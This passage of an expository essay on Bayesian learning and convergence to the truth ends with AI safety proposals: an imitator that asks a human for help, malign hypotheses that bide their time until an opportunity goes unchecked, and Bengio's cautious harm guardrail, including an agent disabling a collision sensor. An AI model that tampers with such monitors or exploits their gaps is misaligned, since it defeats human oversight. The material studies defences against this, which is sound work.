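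The learner in the table can be certain that this won't happen to it because it gives each reversal a low probability. When its probability that the errors will stop is above 0.99, its probability that they will continue is below 0.01. The learner expects this second probability to stay the same on average, so it can give at most a 2 per cent chance to that probability ever reaching one half. The prior probability of ten such reversals is therefore at most 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17, and the prior probability of infinitely many is 0.

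### Large and small sets of sequences

Belot objects that a learner can give probability 0 to a set of sequences that is very large in another sense. He measures size by the topological standard from Freedman's results, where sets of the "first category", also called "meagre" sets, count as negligible.

Belot calls a property of observation sequences typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if further evidence could always refute the hypothesis that the observed sequence belongs to it. For example, the sequences with no errors after case 100 form a nowhere dense set, because any record so far could continue with another error. The set of sequences in which errors eventually stop is meagre, because it combines the sequences with no errors after case 1, those with no errors after case 2, and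 so on.

Meagre sets can also be defined with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence of observations by taking turns, adding any finite number on each turn. Player 1 moves first and tries to make the finished sequence belong to a given set, while Player 2 tries to keep it out. The set is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a strategy that always wins.

The set of sequences on which the learner in the table eventually stops changing its mind is meagre, because Player 2 has a winning strategy. At each turn, Player 2 adds enough successes to push the learner's probability above 0.99, and then one error. Whatever Player 1 does, the finished sequence contains infinitely many reversals, so it falls outside the set and Player 2 wins. On a typical sequence, therefore, this learner keeps changing its mind forever, although it gives that outcome probability 0. The same strategy works against any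 open-minded learner.

### The charge of arrogance

Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed, not to their failure on these sequences. Any rule that turns finite records into guesses, and always remains open to changing its guess, also fails on typical sequences. But someone who follows a non-Bayesian rule can admit that it might fail, whereas adopting a prior commits a Bayesian learner to giving its own failure probability 0.

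He compares tasks of different difficulty. As Freedman's results show, finding a coin's chance of heads is easy, while learning typically fails when the observations can take infinitely many values. Deciding whether a sequence of digits encodes a fraction is harder still, because no prior succeeds on every sequence. Yet a Bayesian learner is equally certain that it will succeed at all of these tasks. It is less than certain only when the evidence plainly cannot distinguish the hypotheses, such as when it must work out from the tosses alone whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

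Changing the prior doesn't help. If a learner's prior fails on only countably many sequences, the learner can spread a little probability over them, and the new prior will succeed on every one. But the new prior fails on infinitely many sequences that the old one handled, and gives those probability 0 instead.

Earlier critics had made part of this case. Belot cites Glymour (1980), John Earman (1992) and Kelly with two colleagues (1997) for the point that the theorems show only what learners believe about their own success. According to Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, Kelly raised a worry closer to Belot's in 1996, that a learner can give probability 1 to its success even though it fails on uncountably many sequences. Kelly blamed countable additivity. Belot's contribution is to use topology instead of counting to judge how large the set of failures is, and to argue that the certainty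 is itself a fault, where others had mostly concluded that the theorems were less reassuring than they seemed.

Belot anticipates the objection that the troublesome sequences are just sceptical fantasies, like the possibility that our senses always deceive us. He answers that the learner in these examples sees every observation correctly, and that the observations eventually refute each wrong hypothesis about the exact sequence.

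Another possible reply is that rational learners should not be open-minded about such questions. Belot imagines someone who watches Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, and records every second which of two points on its surface is closer to the planet. This person thinks the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic. Chaotic motion can look periodic for a long time, so it seems unreasonable to demand that some finite record settle the question permanently.

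Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that closed-mindedness is often harmless and always unavoidable. No prior can be open-minded about every hypothesis, since every prior gives some sequences probability 0. In his example, a learner watches tosses of a coin and assumes that the chance of heads is some fraction, possibly 0 or 1. Once it has seen one head and one tail, it is reasonably certain in advance that the tosses won't eventually all land the same way. This shows that a learner can sometimes reasonably close its mind early, but Belot's argument requires only some cases in which it should not, and Hyperion looks like one.

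He also has an example that applies to learners of every kind. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of snow for the next day. It passes a test if its probabilities match the frequency of snow on average, both on the days for which it announced at least one half and on the days for which it announced less. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will pass this test in the long run. But the forecaster fails if Player 2 makes it snow exactly when the announced probability is below one half, and does so for long enough at each turn. Failure is therefore typical for every Bayesian forecaster. Putnam used the same strategy against computable predictors.

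### Should topology constrain belief?

The game also shows why typicality is an odd guide to belief. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) replied to Belot by applying his standard to ordinary beliefs about coins. It attributes two conditions to him. The first forbids a learner to give probability 1 to any meagre set. The second is stricter and requires the learner to give every meagre set probability 0.

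The sequences of tosses in which the proportion of heads settles down to some value form a meagre set, because at each turn Player 2 can add enough heads to push the proportion above 0.99, then enough tails to push it below 0.01, with both limits moving closer to 1 and 0 as the game goes on. But a learner who thinks the coin is fair is certain that the proportion will settle at one half, and every exchangeable learner is certain that it will settle somewhere, so all of them violate the first condition. The standard is meant to prevent dogmatism, yet to satisfy the second condition a learner must be certain that the proportion will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, and no finite record could change its mind.

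In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), Nielsen and Stewart answered that Belot needs neither condition. He objects that Bayesianism forbids a modest opinion, and this objection doesn't require that everyone hold that opinion. They compare de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Someone might reasonably think the lottery fair, but countable additivity rules this out, because the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, and equal probabilities would add up to 0 if each were 0 and to infinity if each were positive. De Finetti claimed only that the rules of rationality should allow someone to think such a lottery fair. On this reading, Belot's premise is just that a learner is sometimes allowed to give positive probability to a typical set of sequences on which it fails.

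This fits Belot's text better, since his complaint is about what Bayesians are forbidden to think, and it protects his argument from the objection about coins. It doesn't explain why topological size should matter. Huttegger points out that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability is a theory of rational belief, and he sees no reason why either should constrain the other. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with this, and say that we still need an account of when confidence should follow typicality. The game suggests a partial answer. A set is meagre if an opponent who gets infinitely many turns can always steer the sequence out of it. That is relevant if the environment reacts to what the learner believes, as drivers might react to published forecasts, but not if the learner is predicting tosses of an ordinary coin, which nobody steers.

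Cisewski and colleagues prefer to judge a learner's modesty by the range of opinions that evidence can reconcile with its own, with a wider range counting as more modest. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, two learners who agree about which events have probability 0 are each certain that shared evidence will bring their forecasts together. Learners who disagree about this can each adopt a mixture of everyone's opinions, with perhaps 99 per cent of the weight on their own, and the theorem then applies. Someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon is coherent but immodest, because ordinary evidence can reconcile this person only with people who are similarly pessimistic.

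Openness of this kind is valuable, but it does not answer Belot's argument. If two learners differed only in their prior probability of a repair, say 0.5 and 0.6, their confidence would rise and fall together on the sequence in the table. They would agree closely before each error and still both be wrong.

### Long finite records

Huttegger treats infinite sequences, which nobody ever sees, as idealisations of long finite records, and on this view we should read the convergence theorem accordingly. If the learner gives every finite record positive probability, any record that begins a sequence on which it fails also begins one on which it succeeds. The learner therefore can't tell from its observations, however many it makes, which kind of sequence it is watching.

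Huttegger makes this precise using Andrey Kolmogorov's framework, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by an event of probability 0. The set of sequences on which the learner fails then counts as the impossible event, so convergence to the truth holds without exceptions. Huttegger admits that this can look like hiding the failures, but replies that the framework discards only distinctions that could not be detected by any finite observation.

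However, the distinctions that the framework discards depend on the learner's prior, as Huttegger acknowledges. Laplace's learner gives probability 0 to a controller that never errs, so the framework treats "no errors, ever" as the impossible event for that learner. Haldane's learner gives it probability 1/2, so the framework keeps it, even though both learners see the same finite records. Failures to reach the truth disappear from the framework because the learner gave them probability 0, and Belot was asking whether it should have done so.

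The finite reading helps more with the charge of arrogance. The learner in the table gives probability 0 to infinitely many reversals, but some probability to any finite number of them. If only finite records matter, it has not ruled out changing its mind ten times, or a thousand. The reversals still occur on this reading, since the first three in the table happen within 40 cases.

### Giving up countable additivity

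Lévy's law requires countable additivity, and in 2016 Adam Elga suggested that Bayesians could avoid Belot's conclusion by dropping that requirement. In his example, the learner is observing one of two coins, A or B, and gives each probability 1/2. Over any finite record, coin A behaves as if its chance of heads were 10 per cent, but the proportion of heads in the whole infinite sequence is certain to be 90 per cent. For coin B, the two percentages are swapped. Finite additivity allows this because it does not require the probabilities of finite records to determine the probabilities for infinite sequences.

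Suppose about a tenth of the tosses land heads, forever. The learner converges to certainty that it is watching coin A, and hence to the false belief that the long-run proportion of heads will be 90 per cent. The learner assigns probability 1 to failing in this way, so it is not overconfident about its own success.

Cisewski and colleagues deny that this is humility. They redescribe each coin as one whose chance of heads will change, though the learner gives zero probability to the change happening on any particular date. As in the earlier example of an undated change, the learner is always certain that the change is still to come, so it sees nothing wrong with its present conclusion. Elga diagnoses failure from records that run past the change, which the learner is always certain it has not yet seen.

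Both descriptions are right about the mathematics, and together they describe a strange learner. It is certain that the pattern it has observed will reverse, but for any date we name, it is also certain that the reversal will come later.

Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's idea. They prove that any learner's probabilities for finite records can be extended to infinite sequences so that every typical set gets probability 1. If failure on some question is typical for the resulting learner, the learner gives that failure probability 1. They also construct a milder version by mixing an ordinary learner with a measure that gives every event probability 0 or 1, and every typical set probability 1. The mixed learner gives each of its typical failures positive probability, but need not give any of them probability 1.

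*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) examines what these learners go on to believe. It calls a sequence deceptive for a hypothesis if the learner's probability for that hypothesis converges to 1 although it is false, or to 0 although it is true. The learner cannot tell this apart from success, because it approaches certainty in both cases.

In the milder construction, suppose the ordinary learner is exchangeable and has 90 per cent of the weight. The peculiar measure has the other 10 per cent. For each length, it gives probability 1 to a single finite record, and these records form one path. Once the actual record leaves that path, the peculiar measure is refuted and only the ordinary learner remains. The ordinary learner gives probability 0 to the proportion of heads swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. If the proportion does swing in this way, the mixture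 will almost always end up certain that it doesn't. The mixture gave this failure a probability of 10 per cent in advance, but that probability has no effect once the record has left the path.

Learners that give probability 1 to every typical set are worse off. They are certain from the start that the proportion will never settle down, and they are deceived on every sequence in which it does.

Gong and colleagues conclude that a learner is not modest if it gives positive probability to deception and then acts on its certainty anyway. They count Elga's learner as deceived with probability 1, and they rank deception as a worse failure than having credences that swing forever. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes that giving deception positive probability will make a learner act more cautiously. It answers Belot less completely, because he asked only that a rational learner be allowed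 to admit in advance that it might fail, and these learners do.

### Many probabilities instead of one

In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) keeps countable additivity but drops the assumption that a learner has a single probability for each claim. An imprecise learner has a set of probability measures, updates each by conditioning, and is confident of a claim only if every measure in the set gives it a high probability.

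He considers a learner who wonders whether a sequence of zeros and ones is periodic. The learner has a set of probability measures, each of which gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to periodic sequences. The set includes every way of dividing the periodic half that gives each periodic sequence some probability. If the sequence is all zeros, the probability that it is periodic eventually becomes high under each measure, but there is no time by which this has happened for all of them. A fair coin produces 20 zeros in a row about once in a million attempts, but the set includes a measure under which a periodic sequence had only a one-in-a-billion chance of starting that way. After 20 zeros, that measure's probability for "periodic" is about 0.001.

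So each measure succeeds, but the set as a whole does not. Weatherson compares the set to a parliament, which may be entitled to make laws that no member could make alone. He argues that a learner can likewise be modest even if every measure in its set is certain of its own success.

This particular learner is modest, but no evidence would make it confident that the sequence is periodic. Weatherson accepts that this is a fault and adds a requirement that some possible evidence should make the learner confident. His reply also depends on taking the set of measures as a whole to represent the learner's opinions. If the learner were merely undecided about which measure to trust, it would be choosing among measures that Belot has already shown to be immodest.

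### Questions on which success is typical

Zaffora Blando (2024) keeps the Bayesian framework and asks which questions give rise to Belot's problem. The important property is continuity. A question is continuous, roughly, if a finite record always gives its answer to any desired accuracy. She proves that a Bayesian learner succeeds on typical sequences for several classes of questions that are close enough to continuous, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which success is atypical. For some classes of questions that a computer could handle, she also identifies specific typical sets of sequences on which learners succeed for every question in the class.

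"Will the controller err in its first million cases?" is continuous, since a million observations settle it. "Will it ever err?" is nearly continuous, because the first error settles it on every sequence except the one of endless successes. A learner that gives every finite record positive probability therefore reaches the truth on every sequence except, possibly, that one. If it also gives endless success a positive prior, it reaches the truth there too, as we saw at the start. Belot's construction applies to "Will the errors stop?", which stays open after every finite record, but not to "Will it ever err?", because a learner that has seen an error can never be persuaded again that there are none.

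Laplace's learner answers this question correctly on every sequence except endless success, so by the topological standard it does almost as well as possible. But if an engineer has built a perfect controller, endless success is the sequence the learner will face, and being right on the others doesn't help.

### Certainty of learning and confidence in persistence

Suppose a learner gives probability p to some regularity. By Lévy's law, the learner is certain that this probability will converge to 1 if the regularity holds and to 0 if it does not. It must therefore give probability p to converging to 1. The certainty that Belot criticises is the same whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. A learner can be certain that it will find out whether the controller stays reliable and still think the controller is very unlikely to do so.

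A learner can also be certain that it will eventually reach the truth without being certain that it will do so by a particular date. The learner that gave 0.9 to "never breaks" and 0.1 to "breaks at deployment" was always certain that it would learn the truth, but no amount of training reduced its doubt about whether the regularity would persist.

The opposite combination is also possible. Elga's learner expects its own inquiry to fail, which is modest enough to satisfy Belot, but it is confident that the pattern it has observed will continue for any given finite stretch. So modesty about convergence and caution about deployment are independent.

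The theorem by Nielsen and Stewart shows that a learner's probabilities over a deployment of fixed length don't determine whether it is certain that it will reach the truth. We can make any learner certain that its typical failures will occur by changing only its beliefs about infinite sequences, leaving all its probabilities for finite records the same. After every possible training record, the original and modified learners give the same probability that the next million forecasts will all be correct, so it makes no difference which one an engineer uses to decide whether to install the controller for a million forecasts.

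Belot's construction is more relevant to an engineer who waits for the learner to become confident. Suppose the city installs the controller as soon as the learner's probability that the errors have stopped passes 0.99. On the sequence in the table, the next forecast is wrong every time, however often the city withdraws the controller and tries again. Just before each of these errors, the learner gives it a probability of about half a per cent or less. That may be a fair estimate if the errors have nothing to do with the learner's confidence. But if installing the controller causes it to fail, the city will produce the sequence in the table by following its own rule.

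## How many errors can remain after deployment, and can asking for help limit them?

The learner gave each error in that table a low probability, because it was by then nearly certain that the errors had stopped. Log loss is larger the less probability a learner gave to what happened. A learner that averages over a list of hypotheses can't accumulate much more log loss than the best hypothesis on the list. This holds for every sequence, whatever causes the errors.

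### A limit on total surprise

Let Q be a hypothesis on the learner's list with prior weight w. As we saw, the learner's probability P(x) for any record x is at least w × Q(x). Taking negative logarithms in base 2 gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + log(1/w).

A forecaster's probability for a whole record is the product of its probabilities for the successive cases, so −log P(x) is the learner's total log loss and −log Q(x) is the hypothesis's. The learner's total is therefore at most log(1/w) bits higher than the hypothesis's. Sterkenburg gives this proof for any predictor that averages others in this way. The proof doesn't assume that Q is true, that all cases come from one distribution, or that the record has a particular length.

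Suppose w is 2^−20, about one in a million, and Q predicts every case correctly and with certainty, before and after the city installs the controller. Q's log loss is then 0, so the learner's total log loss is at most 20 bits. Over a million cases, that is an average of at most 0.00002 bits per case.

Bayes' rule gives how much of the 20 bits is left when training ends. The posterior weight of Q is w × Q(x)/P(x), so the logarithm of its inverse is log(1/w) minus the extra log loss the learner has already incurred. If training used 5 bits, the posterior weight of Q is 2^−15, and the learner may incur up to 15 more bits of extra loss in deployment. The table shows how many errors of different sizes would use up those 15 bits.

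| Probability the learner gave to what happened | Cost in bits | Most times this can happen with 15 bits left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 1/32,768 | 15 | 1 |

A single prediction that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/32,768 uses all 15 bits. The learner in our earlier example, which faced a change after case 5,000, comes close to this. Its prior for that date allows about 25.6 bits in total. Training used 1 of them, and the first error in deployment used the other 24.6.

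The bound limits the sum of the errors but not their timing, and it does not measure harm. If the learner gave a short delay and a collision the same low probability, either would add the same log loss if it happened.

The remaining allowance can also grow again. In the table of recurring errors, "they never repair the fault" had a prior weight of 1/2, so the learner's total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 1 bit. Yet each late error adds more than 7 bits to the learner's loss. This is possible because the learner predicts each run of successes much better than the hypothesis does, and the error then cancels that gain.

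As with the merging theorems, the guarantee no longer holds if engineers freeze the learner. If a frozen learner gives a probability of 1/32,768 to something that then happens every day, its total loss grows by 15 bits every day, without limit.

### Labelled inputs and neural networks

An engineer usually wants to predict outcomes from inputs, such as whether queues will clear given the vehicle counts, without predicting the inputs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) adapts the bound to this task. The inputs can come from any source. A program generates a label of 0 or 1 from each input, possibly at random, and the learner predicts the label after seeing the input and all earlier input-label pairs. With a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length, the learner's expected log loss exceeds the unavoidable randomness of the labels by at most the length in bits of the shortest program that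 generates them.

That program may be too slow to run, so Bushnaq also considers a learner whose programs have limited time and memory. This learner's total expected log loss is at most the length of any program on its list plus that program's expected log loss. A fast program that predicts fairly well is therefore enough for a useful bound.

He then replaces programs with the parameter settings of a neural network. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a large box of possible settings, updates it by Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of all settings. If we choose any setting as a reference, then over N cases

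learner's log loss ≤ C + Nε + reference setting's log loss,

where both log losses are expected totals. C depends on how much of the box behaves like the reference setting. A setting matches the reference if, for every possible input and label, the logarithms of their two probabilities differ by at most ε bits. If a fraction f of the box matches, then C = log(1/f), so f plays the part that the prior weight w played before.

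The term Nε accounts for the inexact match. Parameters are real numbers, so exact copies of the reference may have zero volume, which would make C infinite. We therefore let a matching setting lose up to ε bits more than the reference on each case, or at most Nε bits over N cases. We can choose any ε, but a larger value reduces C and increases Nε.

Suppose C is 10 × log(1/ε). For 1,000 cases, the best choice of ε is about 0.014, which makes C about 61 bits and Nε about 14, for a total of about 76 bits. If we kept the same ε for a million cases, Nε alone would be about 14,400 bits. Reducing ε to 0.000014 brings the total down to about 175 bits, only about 100 more than for 1,000 cases. Bushnaq asks whether C behaves roughly like this in real networks but doesn't establish that it does.

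The bound includes the reference setting's log loss in deployment as well as in training. If one setting predicts well in both light and heavy traffic, the bound limits the learner's loss even if training had only light traffic. If every setting that fits light traffic fails in heavy traffic, the bound grows with every heavy-traffic case and guarantees little. The same happens if the rule from inputs to labels changes and the change can't be detected from the inputs. The bound is therefore more useful under covariate shift than under concept shift.

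The bound assumes nothing about where inputs come from, so it has to count matches over all possible inputs. Singular learning theory, an existing theory of Bayesian learning in networks, assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so it needs a match only on average over that distribution. When the reference predicts perfectly, C is larger than the corresponding quantity in that theory, because a smaller fraction of the box matches on every input than matches on average. Bushnaq expects C to be smaller, which looks like a slip. Engineers can reduce C if they can rule out some inputs. Bushnaq's example is an image classifier that will never receive pictures above a certain brightness.

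He also asks how closely a network's prior resembles a prior over programs, and states two conjectures:

1. A learner that averages over time-limited programs does as well as one that averages over a network's settings, apart from the bits needed to describe the network's architecture and some rounding.
2. A learner that averages over a network's settings does as well as one that averages over time-limited programs, apart from the bits needed to describe the programs' machine within the network.

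Bushnaq thinks something like conjecture 1 is true, since a program can simulate a network. He expects conjecture 2 to fail for many architectures, because his definition of a network is so broad that it includes families of polynomials. It might hold for networks that can simulate a general computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he couldn't prove it. The hard part is keeping unused parameters from interfering with the simulation, whatever their values. He also leaves open whether sampling methods could estimate C for a real network. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether the bound for a particular network is tens of bits or billions.

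### Following only the most probable hypothesis

The log(1/w) bound applies to a learner that averages over its hypotheses. A MAP predictor, which uses only the most probable hypothesis, can make far more errors. Suppose it has 2^20 hypotheses with nearly equal priors, and the true one has a slightly lower prior than the rest. Each false hypothesis is wrong in exactly one case. The most probable is wrong in case 1, the next most probable in case 2, and so on. The MAP predictor then uses each false hypothesis in the one case where that hypothesis is wrong, so it makes 1,048,575 errors in a row.

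In each of these cases, only one of the averaging learner's remaining hypotheses predicts wrongly. The learner therefore gives the actual outcome a probability close to 1 until very few hypotheses remain, and its total log loss is about 20 bits. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) states that error bounds are typically of the order of log(1/w) for Bayesian averaging and 1/w for MAP prediction.

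Averaging doesn't prevent a single catastrophic error, however. The learner could instead hand the decision to a person when its hypotheses disagree.

### An imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues study a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action instead. The program keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and ranks the models by posterior probability. It includes a model in its top set if the model's posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks the demonstrator to choose.

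Suppose a program imitates a human signal operator at the junction, who must either extend a green light or change it. Three models have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.05, so all three are in the top set.

| | Extend | Change | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with posterior 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model with posterior 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model with posterior 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Imitator | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

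If further evidence removes the least probable model from the top set, the imitator extends with probability 0.7, changes with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2.

This makes the imitator cautious about actions that the operator would rarely take. If the most probable model is the true one, the operator changes the light with probability 0.1. The imitator changes it on its own with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.7, in which case the operator changes it with probability 0.1. The total probability of a change is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. As long as the true model is in the top set, an action's total probability is at most the operator's probability of taking it multiplied by one plus the probability of asking. The total is therefore at most twice the operator's probability in any one step, and it is 0 for an action that the operator would never take.

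*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* makes this precise for demonstrators and environments that may change over time, without any resets. If the true model has prior weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The imitator's probability of asking for help tends to zero, though it may never stop asking entirely. The main theorem applies to events defined over whole histories. It bounds the probability that an event occurs when the imitator acts and the true model stays in the top set, provided the event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. This bound tends to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator tends to zero.

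Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three clients. It had 531,441 models of the demonstrator, with α set to 10^−14. A client would leave if the recommendations were clearly drawn from the wrong distribution. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left.

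The theorems guarantee far less than this. They limit the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, which in this example can't exceed the expected number of questions. With the example's settings, that limit is about 2 × 10^50. The limit on harmful events is similarly loose, since even for a single step it stays above 1 unless the demonstrator's probability for the event has more than ten quadrillion zeros after the decimal point. The theorems show that asking can work in principle, and Cohen and colleagues think better proofs might tighten these limits.

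The main theorem also assumes that the world responds the same way to an action whether the person or the program chose it. If drivers behave worse when they can see the operator's booth is empty, a program that imitates the operator perfectly won't reproduce the operator's results.

### How many questions are necessary?

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that introduced this imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which any safe learner must ask for help very often. There are N equally probable hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses lead to the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, one false hypothesis rules out the correct action and all the other hypotheses lead to it. One hypothesis therefore always differs from the rest, and because the learner can't tell when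 that one is right, it has to ask every time to be safe. Cohen pointed out that earlier answers would eliminate some hypotheses, but accepted the conclusion.

The log-loss bound still holds in this case. If the catastrophic decision comes first, the averaging learner gives the correct action a probability of 1/N and immediately incurs all log N bits of loss that the bound allows. With 2^20 hypotheses, a learner would need to ask about a million questions to be safe from one error with a log loss of 20 bits.

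Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule under which the learner asks for help less often if malign hypotheses have low prior probability. She assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. In the simplest version there are two actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Before each decision, the learner adds up the prior probabilities of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It asks for help unless one total exceeds the other by more than ε or all the surviving hypotheses agree.

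Malign hypotheses alone can't produce a lead of more than ε, so the learner would have made the same choice without them. Kosoy assumes that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe. While the surviving hypotheses have a total prior probability well above ε, the learner asks only when they are almost evenly split, and each answer eliminates about half of that total. This stage takes about log(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a prior probability of at least δ, so the learner asks at most about ε/δ more questions.

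If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the two stages take about 10 and 1,000 questions. Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for deterministic humans, but thought ε/δ might be 2^100 or more, in which case the learner would need about 10^30 questions or more. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow as the square of ε/δ. He also worried that efficient programs may, like a MAP predictor, run only one hypothesis most of the time, so that tracking enough competing hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for every prediction by ε/δ.

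The number of questions also depends on when the malign hypotheses first depart from the truth. One answer can eliminate a thousand of them if they all depart at the same step, but the learner may need a thousand answers if they depart at different steps. Cohen expected many to depart at the same steps, since some moments offer much more influence than others and no single hypothesis gains by helping to exhaust the operator. Christiano replied that if there are more capable malign hypotheses than questions available, some good opportunity will go unchecked. Settling their disagreement would require knowing what such hypotheses would be like.

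Another commenter questioned the safety assumption itself, pointing out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis. At the junction, one safe plan might give the main road a green light in even minutes and the side road a green light in odd minutes, while another safe plan does the reverse. A controller that takes the main road's signal from one plan and the side road's from the other could give both roads a green light at once.

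### A cautious estimate of harm

A guardrail can estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, rather than asking what a person would do, and block the action if the estimate is too high. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses an example to show why the estimate should consider several theories. A robot must go through one of two doors, and two equally probable theories fit everything it has seen. In the first theory, the left door leads to deaths and the right door to cake. In the second, the left door leads to cake and the right door to nothing. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it has a one in four chance of causing deaths, because it may pick the second theory when the first is true. A robot that considers both theories takes the right door, since neither theory predicts deaths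 there.

Averaging harm estimates across many theories may hide a correct warning from an improbable one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. They multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and select the theory with the highest product. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the theories are all distinct and the true one has positive prior probability, then after enough observations the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any theory with a higher product must predict at least as much harm. The result doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

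If the data may shift, the true theory might not become the most probable, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of this posterior never rises on average under the true process, so a betting argument like the one for martingales applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, not Kosoy's minimum prior. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.0005.

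The guardrail can then use the same kind of top set as the imitator, and take the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in that set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every proposed action. The guarantee requires no waiting period and covers deployment as well as training.

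The drawback is excessive caution. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.9999 to "never breaks" and 0.0001 to "breaks at deployment", with a break certain to cause harm. The average estimate of harm from deployment is 0.0001. If α is 0.00005, the theory of a break is in the top set, and the cautious estimate is 1. Training can't change the odds between these two theories, so the guardrail will block deployment of the controller forever, whether or not it would break. Bengio and colleagues list this problem as open and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

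Their experiment shows the same trade-off. In each of 10,000 games of at most 25 steps, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten options. Each option has ten known features, and a hidden list determines which features add to its average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. A reward above a certain limit makes the device explode and ends the game, so the agent is drawn towards options that can destroy it.

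When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At middle values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the lists, and was sometimes worse on both deaths and reward. The theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024, which is towards the end of the scale where the guardrail blocks the most.

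The threshold for blocking an action matters too. In the experiment, the agent often died when the threshold was 0.1, even with a guardrail that used the true probability of harm. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying. Correct estimates for each action therefore don't make a long deployment safe unless the threshold is low enough for the number of actions.

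Bengio and colleagues compare the theory "this variable is 1 when harm occurs" with "this variable is 1 when the system records harm". While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so their relative odds never change. If an agent could disable the collision sensor at the junction, for example, only the theory about actual harm would still predict a 1 when a collision occurs. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the top set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm also treats tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

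### Newer proposals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds a broader proposal on this approach. Its "Scientist AI" would explain data and answer questions, and would keep a posterior over many theories, favouring simple ones, to avoid overconfidence in a single explanation. Under the rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), such a predictor should withhold an answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by at least a threshold amount.

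On a log-odds scale, a small increase in the probability of harm counts for more when harm is otherwise unlikely. Going from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70 to the natural log-odds, while going from 30 to 31 per cent adds only 0.05. Comparing a predictor with abstention is better than treating every refusal as harmless, but it does not measure the harm that happens under abstention. If abstaining leads to an accident 30 per cent of the time, a predictor that leads to accidents just as often still passes the comparison.

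Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent a prior that allows a reward of −L, where L is large, even though actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar action reliably gives a reward of 0.9. A new action that would otherwise give 1 is not worth taking if the agent sees more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that it leads to −100 forever. If even the best available plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. With L at 100, that happens when the agent sees about a 2 per cent chance of the worst outcome under that plan.

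The method uses hypotheses like "correct until installation and wrong afterwards". A short program can identify the moment of installation, so a prior that favours short programs gives a small weight to everything changing then, and a large L makes that weight important. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that a sufficiently simple new event never happens under the agent's control before it has happened under a mentor's. They also prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps.

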